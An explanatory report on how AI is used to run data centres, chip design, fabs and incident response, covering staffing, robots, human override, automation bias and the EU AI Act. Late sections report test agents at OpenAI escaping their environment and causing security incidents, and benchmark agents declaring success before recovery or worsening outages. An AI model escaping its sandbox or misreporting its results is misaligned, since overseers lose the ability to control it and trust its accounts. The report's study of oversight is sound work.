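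Amazon has kept expanding its use of agents, including the one that triages alarms for the team that runs Kiro. At the company's annual conference in December, chief executive Matt Garman put governance and security at the centre of AWS's plans for agents, according to *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (Kelly, 2026).

Giving people and AI systems separate identities helps only while people can still log in with theirs. According to *AWS* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site outages.live, connectivity problems in Northern Virginia on November 15, 2026 affected both Kiro and IAM Identity Center, the sign-in service that AWS recommends for all human operators. The notice gave no cause. An engineer who lost access to Kiro that day might also have had trouble logging in to take over by hand.

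## What work remains with human staff

The table divides each job described so far into five steps. Monitoring means noticing that something needs attention, and diagnosis means working out why. A person or a system then chooses an action, approves it and carries it out (actuation). For a chip design, monitoring means measuring how good the design is, and actuation means releasing it to the factory. "Unclear" means the companies have published too little to tell.

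| Case | Monitoring | Diagnosis | Decision | Approval | Actuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling (Google's 2018 loop) | Ordinary automation | Unclear | AI | Ordinary automation | Ordinary automation |
| Chip layout (AlphaChip) | Ordinary automation | Unclear | AI | People | People |
| Chip-design agents (Synopsys, Cadence) | Ordinary automation | AI | AI | People at tape-out, unclear before it | People |
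| Fabs | Ordinary automation, with AI for images of defects | AI and people | Ordinary automation and AI, in unclear proportions | Unclear | Ordinary automation for wafers, people for repairs |
| Incident response (Google's AI Operator) | Ordinary automation | AI | AI | People for critical incidents, ordinary automation for minor ones | Ordinary automation |

Some of these cells are debatable. On Google's scale, the AI both approves and takes action in minor incidents. The table lists those steps under ordinary automation because Actus, which consists mostly of fixed rules, makes the last check and carries out the change.

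AI appears in the decision column of every row, while older software does most of the monitoring and actuation. This is roughly what one would expect, because a rule that compares a temperature with a limit is easy to write, and computers could move valves and divert traffic long before they were connected to neural networks. The judgement between those steps was harder to write down. Engineers used to exercise that judgement in chip design and incident response. In cooling and lot dispatching, AI mostly replaced or adjusted rules that engineers had written years earlier, so fewer people gave up decisions they had been making.

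The main work left to staff is approving decisions, and which ones they approve seems to depend on how often a decision comes up and how hard it is to undo. Nobody could usefully approve a cooling instruction every five minutes, or 288 a day, and a bad one can be corrected by the next. A tape-out, when a finished chip design is sent for manufacturing, happens once per version of a chip and can't be reversed. Incident response falls between the two in frequency and reversibility, which may be why Google splits it by severity.

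Chip fabs are an exception to this pattern. Software sends batches of wafers from tool to tool without human approval, even though a ruined wafer can't be repaired. Each decision puts at most 25 wafers at risk, and there are too many decisions for people to review, so fabs rely on catching bad runs early.

The incident-response row would also look different at most other companies. With Anthropic's on-call agent and the Amazon agent that triages Kiro's alarms, engineers decide what to do, approve it and usually carry it out themselves.

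### In the command centre and on site

People still work in control rooms even when monitoring is automatic. Digital Journal's *Data centre command hub keeps AI up and running* (2026), an AFP story from September, describes analysts surrounded by digital maps and dashboards at the Singapore command centre of Digital Realty, a US company that operates data centres around the world. A room like this lets one team watch many buildings. Software can put an alarm on a map, but presumably the analysts still have to judge whether it matters and whom to call.

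A learned controller can speed up a pump, but it can't replace the pump's bearings, so repairs still require someone near the equipment. The Straits Times' *Data centre ‘building doctor’* (2026) profiles one such person, Keith Fong, a mechanical engineer whose job is to keep a data centre's power and cooling running around the clock.

Servers also need people to do physical work on them. On Google's *SRE Prodcast*, a host asked Peter Pellerzi whether a working data centre was full of people pushing buttons or totally autonomous, and he answered "somewhere in the middle". He said the process for dealing with broken parts was highly automated, but his examples were about finding the part. Software identifies the bad hard drive, memory or power supply, so no one has to walk along the rows looking for a missing light.

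Power equipment matters most for keeping a site running. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 56% of the 85 operators who answered a question about the cause of their latest serious outage blamed power. In a separate Uptime survey, the most common cause of power-related failures was the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that bridges a power cut. The switches that transfer the load came second, and generators third. An AI might predict some of these failures, but an electrician has to repair the equipment.

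The same is true of fab tools, which technicians still have to open and repair even when AI suggests the fix.

Building data centres takes far more people than running them. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) reviewed several economic reports and found that a data centre needs 1,000 to 10,000 construction workers and 50 to 400 permanent staff. Georgia's state auditors counted 28,350 data centre construction jobs in 2025 and 5,471 permanent ones, according to Classet's company blog.

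Robots have started to do some of the construction. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) describes a pilot in which machines from DEWALT and August Robotics drilled more than 90,000 holes in concrete floors, for server racks and the supports of overhead pipes and cables. The companies report that 99.97% of the holes were accurate and that the robots saved roughly 80 weeks across ten projects. Ticong's *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (2026) reports that 72-ton robots are helping to build the solar power supply at Hyperion, Meta's largest data centre project. In both jobs, the robots repeat the same action thousands of times on open ground or a bare floor, before there are any cables to damage.

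### What robots do inside data centres

Robots in data centres in 2026 mostly move equipment, inspect or clean. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, says that Meta uses autonomous machines at several sites to move heavy server racks and track inventory. The inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Staff have to carry some of the machines between buildings. The data centre company Digital Edge reports that it has a cleaning robot in Seoul that opens doors and uses the lift by itself, and a drone that photographs a building from above to find faults. It was still exploring patrol robots.

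Repair robots are still being tested. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. They work under supervision and are slower than technicians. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on, and ABB machines that remove and reinsert components, which often fixes a bad connection. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

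Meta set up a robotics team for its data centres in 2019, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*.

Microsoft's robots have done more delicate work in experiments. *CRAFT*, a page about the company's robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Microsoft reports a high success rate but doesn't give the number. In another experiment, one arm parted tangled cables with a tool modelled on chopsticks while a second arm plugged in a transceiver, which converts signals between light and electricity. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling of the newer GB300 systems. The two accounts are compatible because replacing connectors on a single switch is much easier than wiring a whole system in a crowded hall.

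Cables are difficult for robots because they bend, hide one another and look alike, and snagging the wrong one can cause an outage. Data Center Frontier lists cabling among the valuable jobs that remain hard to automate, along with swapping server components in racks not designed for robots. In January 2026, it expected basic handling tasks to become partly autonomous in two to four years. In a 2024 paper, Microsoft called a self-maintaining data centre "many years away".

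Humanoid robots are further behind. In June 2026 Hyperscale Data, an American company, announced that it would put humanoids in its own data centre in Michigan (ServerNews, *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*, 2026). Its subsidiary had not yet begun producing the first 30. Google has advertised for a *Principal Hardware Robotics Engineer, Data Centers*, at up to $382,000 a year before bonuses, to oversee the deployment of mobile robots and arms that can handle delicate hardware. The advertisement is good evidence that Google wants such robots, but it doesn't show that Google has them working.

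### Which tasks operators would trust to AI

Uptime's survey, which ran in April and May 2026, also asked data centre owners and operators where they would let AI make operational decisions, assuming it had been adequately trained on past data. They could choose as many answers as they liked. The question had 630 respondents in 2025 and 613 in 2026.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
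| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Operators trust AI far less when it would control equipment. Fewer than a third would let it adjust setpoints, even within preset limits, as Google's cooling system has done since 2018.

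Donnellan and colleagues conclude that trust has declined for most uses. The evidence for a decline is weak, because samples of this size can easily differ by up to about five percentage points by chance. The gap between 71% and 16% is far too large to be due to chance.

The question also didn't specify a kind of AI. An operator who pictured a chatbot would probably answer differently from one who pictured a controller with a fixed list of settings and a fallback. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change as operators try specialist tools. The respondents come from banks, telecoms firms, governments and many other organisations, so the results are weak evidence about Google or Meta, whose engineers build their own controllers.

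The share of operators who see a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI has fallen from 51% to 40% since 2025, a drop too large to be chance. Just over half still expect AI to make staff more productive. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) suggests that AI could also simplify some roles, which would make entry-level jobs quicker to fill.

### Who is hard to hire

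Operators could use help because qualified staff are hard to find and keep. In the same survey, 53% of 607 respondents had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, matching the share reporting a gap in junior operations staff. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the shortage to growth and to experienced people retiring.

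Construction has the same shortage of workers on a larger scale. Private spending on building US data centres rose 23% in a year, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). A trade association estimate cited by the consultancy Chmura says US construction as a whole needs about 349,000 additional workers in 2026 to meet demand. Meta has started programmes meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year, so it evidently doesn't expect robots to fill those jobs soon.

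The evidence on reliability engineers is thinner and mixed. In an interview reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), Venkat Ramakrishnan of NeuBird AI said that companies have more infrastructure to manage with smaller teams and "cannot hire at scale". One customer had a chat channel of 900 people just to sort incidents. NeuBird sells an agent that replaces the incident commander, who coordinates the response, so Ramakrishnan has a commercial incentive to describe the problem this way. Anthropic, however, was still hiring reliability engineers in March 2026.

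Ramakrishnan also said the agent could build a security patch and roll it out in "milliseconds to seconds", with the customer's approvals. No one can read a patch that fast, so the approval would have to be a rule that someone wrote beforehand. Instead of reviewing each change, staff would decide which changes can go out without review.

### Fewer people per megawatt, or fewer people

A company can need fewer people per unit of computing and still employ more people overall. Suppose it runs a 25-megawatt site with 50 staff, then builds a 400-megawatt campus with 400 staff. The campus has one person per megawatt instead of two, but it employs eight times as many people.

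The number of people working in American data centres grew from 306,000 in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025). Employment seems to have levelled off more recently. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 467,500 workers in computing infrastructure, web hosting and similar services in January 2026 and 466,100 in May. The two agencies may not count quite the same jobs, so the lower 2026 figures aren't good evidence that employment has fallen since 2023.

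Over roughly the same period, the industry's revenue kept growing, and in the last quarter of 2025 it was 13.9% higher than a year before, according to Vertical IQ's *Data Processing & Hosting*. If employment had stayed level over that year, each dollar of revenue would have needed about 12% less labour. That is only a rough guide to computing per worker, and these figures don't show that AI was the cause, since larger buildings and ordinary automation would have the same effect.

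Estimates of the number of jobs at a single site vary widely. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* says large projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent jobs. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (2026), Oracle's Josh Pitcock claims that an AI site typically has more than a thousand as operations grow. Oracle wants local communities to welcome its data centres and doesn't say which jobs it counts. Still, both estimates could be right, because an AI campus can be many times the size of an ordinary data centre.

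Public staffing figures are scarcer for fabs. Samsung and SK hynix do not seem to have said how many people their autonomous factories would still need in 2030, or how many they need now per thousand wafers.

One of Meta's technicians told WIRED that a robot that could reliably swap cables might eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Meta could then run up to five times as many data centres with the same number of people in those roles. Those workers would lose their jobs only if Meta grew more slowly than that. TechRepublic suggests the more likely result is expansion without hiring technicians at the same rate.

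The number of people a site needs depends on emergencies as well as routine work. Someone has to be there if several machines fail together at night, and a robot that swaps cables can't restart a chiller. In 2023 Microsoft blamed an outage at an Australian data centre on having too few staff available. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft seeks robotics expert to transform datacenter operations* (2023) reported that within weeks the company was advertising for a manager with a robotics background.

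## Whether people can still take back control

Staff who approve an AI's decisions may also need to stop it and carry on without it. To do that, they need a switch the AI can't block, enough time to notice a fault, and either the skill to keep the system running themselves or a fallback controller that can. The company must also be willing to accept the cost. Most of the systems in use have a reasonable switch, but whether staff could still do the work is much less certain.

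### Whether the AI can block the switch

In the better-designed systems, the AI sends its instructions through software it doesn't control. Google's cooling AI can act only through a local control system, and operators can leave AI mode at any time. At the Trane sites, the AI could not control the plant until an operator flipped a switch. Google's incident agent, AI Operator, can change live systems only through Actus, which also contains the Red Button for stopping agents. Engineers can decline to use what AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve produce, because both finish their work before anyone uses the result, though for a chip the engineers have to decide before tape-out.

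An agent that uses an engineer's login is harder to stop than one with its own. The engineer can close the program, but if a colleague cancels the login to stop the agent, the engineer loses access too, perhaps in the middle of a repair.

People also have to be willing to take back control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions an automated plant whose operators went back to manual control at night unless a manager was there. Those operators knew how to run the plant themselves, and operators who had never done so would probably hesitate much longer.

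### How quickly a server hall overheats

Take a hall with 5,000 cubic metres of air and servers that give off 1 MW of heat. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and it takes about 1 kilojoule to warm a kilogram of air by 1°C. If the cooling stops and only the air absorbs the heat, then

time per degree = (5,000 × 1.2 × 1 kJ) ÷ 1,000 kJ per second = 6 seconds.

The hall would warm by 10°C in a minute. This is broadly in line with a white paper from Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder write that the air could easily warm by 5°C a minute or more at first.

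In practice the servers, walls and floor absorb heat as well. Lin and colleagues assume racks that weigh 545 kg and draw 4 kW each. A 1 MW hall would hold 250 of them, weighing about 136 tonnes in total. If warming a kilogram of rack by 1°C takes about 0.5 kilojoules, roughly the figure for steel, the racks need 68 megajoules per degree, compared with 6 for the air. If the racks and air warmed together, each degree would take 74 seconds.

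Heat takes time to get into the metal, though, so the air warms quickly at first. In one simulation by Lin and colleagues, the temperature rose by 4.1°C in the first 30 seconds but by only 2.6°C between the first minute and the fifth.

Denser racks would heat the hall faster. At 40 kW each, 25 racks would produce the same 1 MW, and if each weighed no more than one of the less dense racks, the hall would warm by one degree every 13 seconds. The table shows how much the hall would warm before each response took effect. The delays for the local controller and the engineer are assumptions.

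| Response | Delay | Air alone | Air and 4 kW racks | Air and 40 kW racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local controller starts a standby pump | 10 seconds | 1.7°C | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Google's cooling AI sends its next instruction | 5 minutes | 50°C | 4°C | 23°C |
| Engineer in the building reaches the pump | 10 minutes | 100°C | 8°C | 47°C |

The servers would shut down long before the hall reached the highest of these temperatures. The first response therefore has to come from simple automation beside the equipment. Even the AI may be too slow, because it sends instructions only every five minutes. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

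Companies can give people more time to act. If batteries keep the fans and pumps running until the generators start, the cold water already in the pipes keeps absorbing heat. A tank with 50 cubic metres of chilled water, allowed to warm by 8°C, would absorb the hall's full 1 MW for about 28 minutes. Spare cooling capacity and chillers that restart quickly also help. Lin and colleagues describe an example without such measures, in which the generator started after one minute but the chiller took 12, and the room stayed too hot until about 17 minutes after the power failed.

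Liquid cooling leaves people far less time to act. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a powerful chip can reach its temperature limit less than a second after the coolant stops flowing. The chip then shuts itself down. Vertiv sells backup power for these systems, so it has an interest in the warning, but even if the chip took ten times as long to reach its limit, nobody could react in time.

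### When staff had almost three hours

A failure at Microsoft's Sydney data centre in August 2023 shows that time alone is not enough. A dip in the mains voltage knocked out all five working chillers, and only one of the two spares started, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The three staff on duty that night followed the written emergency procedure, but it didn't bring the chillers back. Microsoft said three people were too few to restart them in time.

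According to Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), the chillers failed at 08:43 UTC, and several restarts had not stabilised them by 11:15. Two data halls shut down at 11:34. Ozar's timeline records this as a decision, while Microsoft's statement in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage* says temperature warnings triggered a shutdown "by design". The shutdown protected the stored data, but the last databases were still recovering nine hours later.

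After an outage that it blamed partly on staffing, Microsoft raised the night team from three to seven. The extra technicians were there to restart the chillers by hand until the company had changed the chillers' control software to prevent the failure, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*. So Microsoft still expected the lasting solution to come from better local automation.

Slow faults give people more time but are harder to notice. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. If a pump is wearing out, the controller runs it faster and the temperature stays normal until the pump can't go any faster. A person watching the screen would see nothing wrong, and people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Software therefore has to raise the alarm, and it should monitor how fast the controller is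 running the pump as well as the temperature.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

Bainbridge studied process plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument applies to most of the systems that AI now runs. Designers automate the tasks they can describe exactly and leave the rest, mostly abnormal situations they couldn't predict, to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest part of the job without the routine work that used to provide practice.

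To take over, an operator needs a feel for the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting, but one who is out of practice may overshoot repeatedly and then struggle to tell whether the plant or the last correction is at fault. The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves, which people learn by acting and seeing the results.

Finally, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build this picture. An engineer woken by an alert has to make the first decisions without one.

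Supervising the computer is also difficult. Bainbridge writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Companies install automatic control because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

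She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have those skills. This leads to her final irony, that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

Google's cooling AI is a partial exception because it falls back on a set of rules, so operators don't have to choose every setting themselves. The argument fits incident response much better, because an engineer usually takes over when an agent can't resolve an incident.

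### Evidence on lost skill and wrong advice

Experiments support Bainbridge's argument more strongly for thinking skills than for physical control. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Diagnosing a failed service or a strange reading in a cooling plant is much more like these mental tasks than like flying by hand.

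Some evidence from medicine suggests that working with AI may weaken people's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. But the comparison covered only about three months before and three months after the AI was introduced, so if the AI did cause the drop, skill can fade quickly.

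The results for wrong advice are clearer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Students with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that the recommendations were wrong.

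Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. The experiment had no scans without a suggestion, so part of the difference between right and wrong suggestions may be due to the right ones improving accuracy.

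Suppose an incident agent proposes the wrong action 5% of the time, and engineers catch wrong proposals as often as those radiologists gave the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. Of the five wrong actions in every 100 proposals, about three would still be approved if the engineers matched the most experienced radiologists, and four if they matched the least experienced. Engineers may do better because they can look at live data and ask colleagues, but approval at these rates is a weak safeguard.

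Checking a computer's work also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Whether manual skill is worth preserving

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who describe Google's incident agents, think that trying to preserve manual skills that don't scale is counterproductive. They want engineers to set the limits for agents, check the data used to test them and supervise how they behave. They have a point, because some manual skills are losing their value. Undoing a faulty release used to be a standard repair. If AI-written changes arrive so fast that dozens follow the faulty one, even an engineer who is very good at rollbacks can't go back to the old version without also removing the later bug fixes and security patches.

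Supervising agents seems to depend on experience handling incidents. Google's best data for testing agents comes from records of how engineers handled real incidents. If agents handle most incidents, engineers will produce fewer new examples, and fewer people will be able to tell whether an agent's answer was right. An engineer who has never drained a failing cell will also find it harder to decide when an agent may do so.

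Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, worries that engineers may learn nothing from an incident if Claude finds the error and they only approve a repair that works. Junior engineers would then face a hard incident without having practised on easy ones. Palcuie also sees a problem with incentives. Small teams take turns on call partly because people woken by a fault want to remove its cause, and that motive weakens if an agent deals with the fault while they sleep.

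Sylvain Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take much longer. He offers no data, and his employer, Rootly, has a partnership with a company that provides incident simulations. The prediction is still plausible given the pilot study, and companies could test it by publishing separate repair times for complex incidents.

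Kalache wants engineers to train as pilots do. Modern aircraft engines shut down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a shutdown outside a simulator, but American captains still must complete training or a check every six months. Practice doesn't guarantee the right response. In 2015 the crew of a TransAsia aircraft misidentified an engine problem, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Simulators also can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for diagnosis instead of a fixed response to each failure.

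She also suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Operators of a cooling plant could similarly run it on the old rules one day a month. At a 110 MW site where switching off the AI costs about $3,000 a day, this would cost about $36,000 a year and also show whether the fallback still works.

Practice on real incidents has a bigger drawback, because customers may have to wait. If Meta's engineers handled one incident in ten without agents, and the medians of 3.8 hours with agents and 9.5 before are treated as averages, the overall time would rise to about 4.4 hours, still less than half the old figure. A company could limit the harm by choosing minor incidents. Google's view is reasonable for skills that no longer solve anything, but diagnosis still does, and a modest amount of practice seems well worth the delay.

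### What companies do with the savings

Once a company is using the computing capacity or electricity that AI has saved, or has moved its staff to other work, it will find it harder to switch the AI off.

Suppose a service has 20 incidents a week, and each takes an engineer eight hours to handle. That is 160 hours of work, enough for four full-time engineers. An agent cuts the work to two hours per incident, and the company moves three of the four engineers to other jobs. The company can still switch the agent off, but the remaining engineer could then do only 40 of the 160 hours of work each week.

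People cannot run some systems manually, such as TSMC's fabs and the largest training runs. The practical fallback for AI there is older automation, so engineers need to maintain it even if it rarely runs.

### Agents as first responders

Boris Tane (August 2026) argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should answer every alert and wake an engineer only when they can't solve the problem. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely because engineers have limited attention. An agent could investigate thousands of small signs of trouble, such as a service that has become 3% slower, before an outage occurs. It would call an engineer only about something new, with the evidence already collected.

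The proposal is more cautious than its title. Tane wants an investigation to end in a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects, although the agent could also trigger some repairs automatically. He suggests starting by giving the agent read access and one noisy alert that everyone dismisses, and counting for two weeks how often engineers find anything the agent missed. Tane is building a company, Polylane, based on the idea.

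This trial is a sensible first step, but it can't show that an agent is ready to act. Suppose the alert goes off ten times a day and one in 200 alerts is real. Two weeks would produce 140 alerts, with about an even chance that none of them is real. If none is, an agent that dismissed every alert would get a perfect score. The team would also need to replay old failures and see whether the agent raises the alarm.

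Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when they are out of their depth, and public tests give reason to doubt that they can. In *Incident-Arena*, agents often declared success before the service had recovered. Letting Claude decide whether to wake an engineer, as Anthropic does for its code-testing system, is less risky than doing the same for a service with millions of users.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents, but he worries about a complex one that they can't repair. The agents would make it worse by trying, and people would join only after several failed attempts. Those people would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents kept making changes.

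Parts of this scenario have already happened. Some agents in *SRE-Marathon* left users worse off than if nobody had acted, and in the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to switch off conventional automation that kept removing healthy equipment. AI Operator is designed to try again with a new plan when its first repair fails.

The Red Button should stop engineers and agents at Google from working against each other, but it doesn't show what the agents did before someone pressed it. If an agent has attempted three changes and each may or may not have taken effect, the system could be in any of eight states. After ten such changes, there are 1,024 possible states. A record of every change removes much of this uncertainty. Limiting attempts would also help. For example, an agent could be allowed to try a change once and, if it failed, undo it and call a person.

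Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, which advises companies on incidents, would give agents only read access during an incident. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, a discussion published by Salter (2026), she argues that any access powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too, and that responders don't need the confusion of undoing a strange decision made at AI speed. She would rather use AI to help people understand the system, find the right expert or notice that a colleague needs a break.

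An agent with read-only access can still do harm by giving bad advice. Long says that wrong AI predictions harm a team's performance much more than correct ones improve it. If a wrong suggestion wastes three times as much time as a correct one saves, an agent has to be right more than 75% of the time to save time overall. Meta's agents get their first hypothesis right only about 40% of the time, yet incidents there became much shorter. If the agents caused that improvement, a wrong hypothesis must waste less than two-thirds as much time as a correct one saves, probably because engineers can reject it quickly. In Google's controlled test, suggestions also shortened incidents, by 10%. Long's warning may be right for particular incidents, but it doesn't seem to hold on average at these companies.

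Engineers' own impressions are poor evidence for either side. Long's colleague John Allspaw cites a 2025 trial by METR in which software developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. Models have improved enough since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what the developers felt and what the researchers measured is still a good reason to time incidents instead of asking engineers whether the agent helped.

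Read-only access can slow recovery, because someone has to carry out the repair, and the repair took most of the time in Google's outage of June 2025. But that repair used a newly prepared switch to address a worldwide failure, the kind of incident in which a mistaken agent could do the most damage. Long's rule is better for unfamiliar or widespread incidents. Tane's approach makes more sense for a few routine repairs that are easy to undo, such as restarting one failed program, provided that something other than the agent decides which incidents are routine.

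### Whether to believe the agent's account

Staff often learn what an agent is doing from the agent itself. Google shows engineers AI Operator's reasoning as it works, and reviewers at Anthropic rely on Claude to mark anything it is unsure about. These accounts are useful only if they are reasonably complete and honest.

An event in 2026 is a reason not to rely on them alone. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hochstein concludes that agents can pursue a goal in ways people would never have expected. An engineer who reads an agent's account will probably look for mistakes a colleague might make, and could miss a step no colleague would have taken.

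The escape also matters for the stop switch, because a switch is safe from an agent only while the agent stays within the access it was given.

Staff can guard against a misleading account by checking important facts without going through the agent. Actus queries Google's systems itself to see whether a repair worked, and a fab can measure real wafers to test a model's predictions. In a server hall, a temperature sensor wired directly to a local alarm would alert staff to overheating even if the agent didn't report it.

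### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and use a button or similar control to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A company that uses such a system has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

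This would be a useful rule for AI infrastructure, but it requires less than a real override. A data centre that shut down without damaging its servers would have halted safely, even though all its customers would lose service. Article 14 also doesn't require a company to keep staff who can do the work without the AI.

The rule will probably apply to few of the systems that run AI's infrastructure. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes critical digital infrastructure, but the European Commission's draft guidelines interpret this narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), to qualify, the AI must help to manage or operate the infrastructure and be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. A national authority must also have designated the company using the AI as a critical entity under a separate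 EU law.

The European Commission gives a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. AI that handles trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load is not high-risk. Google's incident agents would almost certainly not be high-risk either, because they protect a service from interruption rather than a building from damage. Chip design and chip factories are not in any of the infrastructure categories on the high-risk list.

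It is less clear whether an AI that controls cooling qualifies. If it only saves energy, it counts as optimisation and is excluded. If a company relies on it to stop servers from overheating, it might qualify, because the guidelines count preventing property damage as a safety function.

The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Most systems in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a cooling controller every day, as in the Trane trials, would count. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

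The draft does give companies one good incentive, which is to keep safety systems separate from AI. It treats an AI tool that predicts maintenance for a gas pipeline as outside the high-risk class if safety systems keep working independently of the tool. By the same reasoning, a data centre owner could keep a cooling AI out of that class by leaving protection against overheating to a separate local system. This arrangement also gives staff the best chance of switching the AI off safely.
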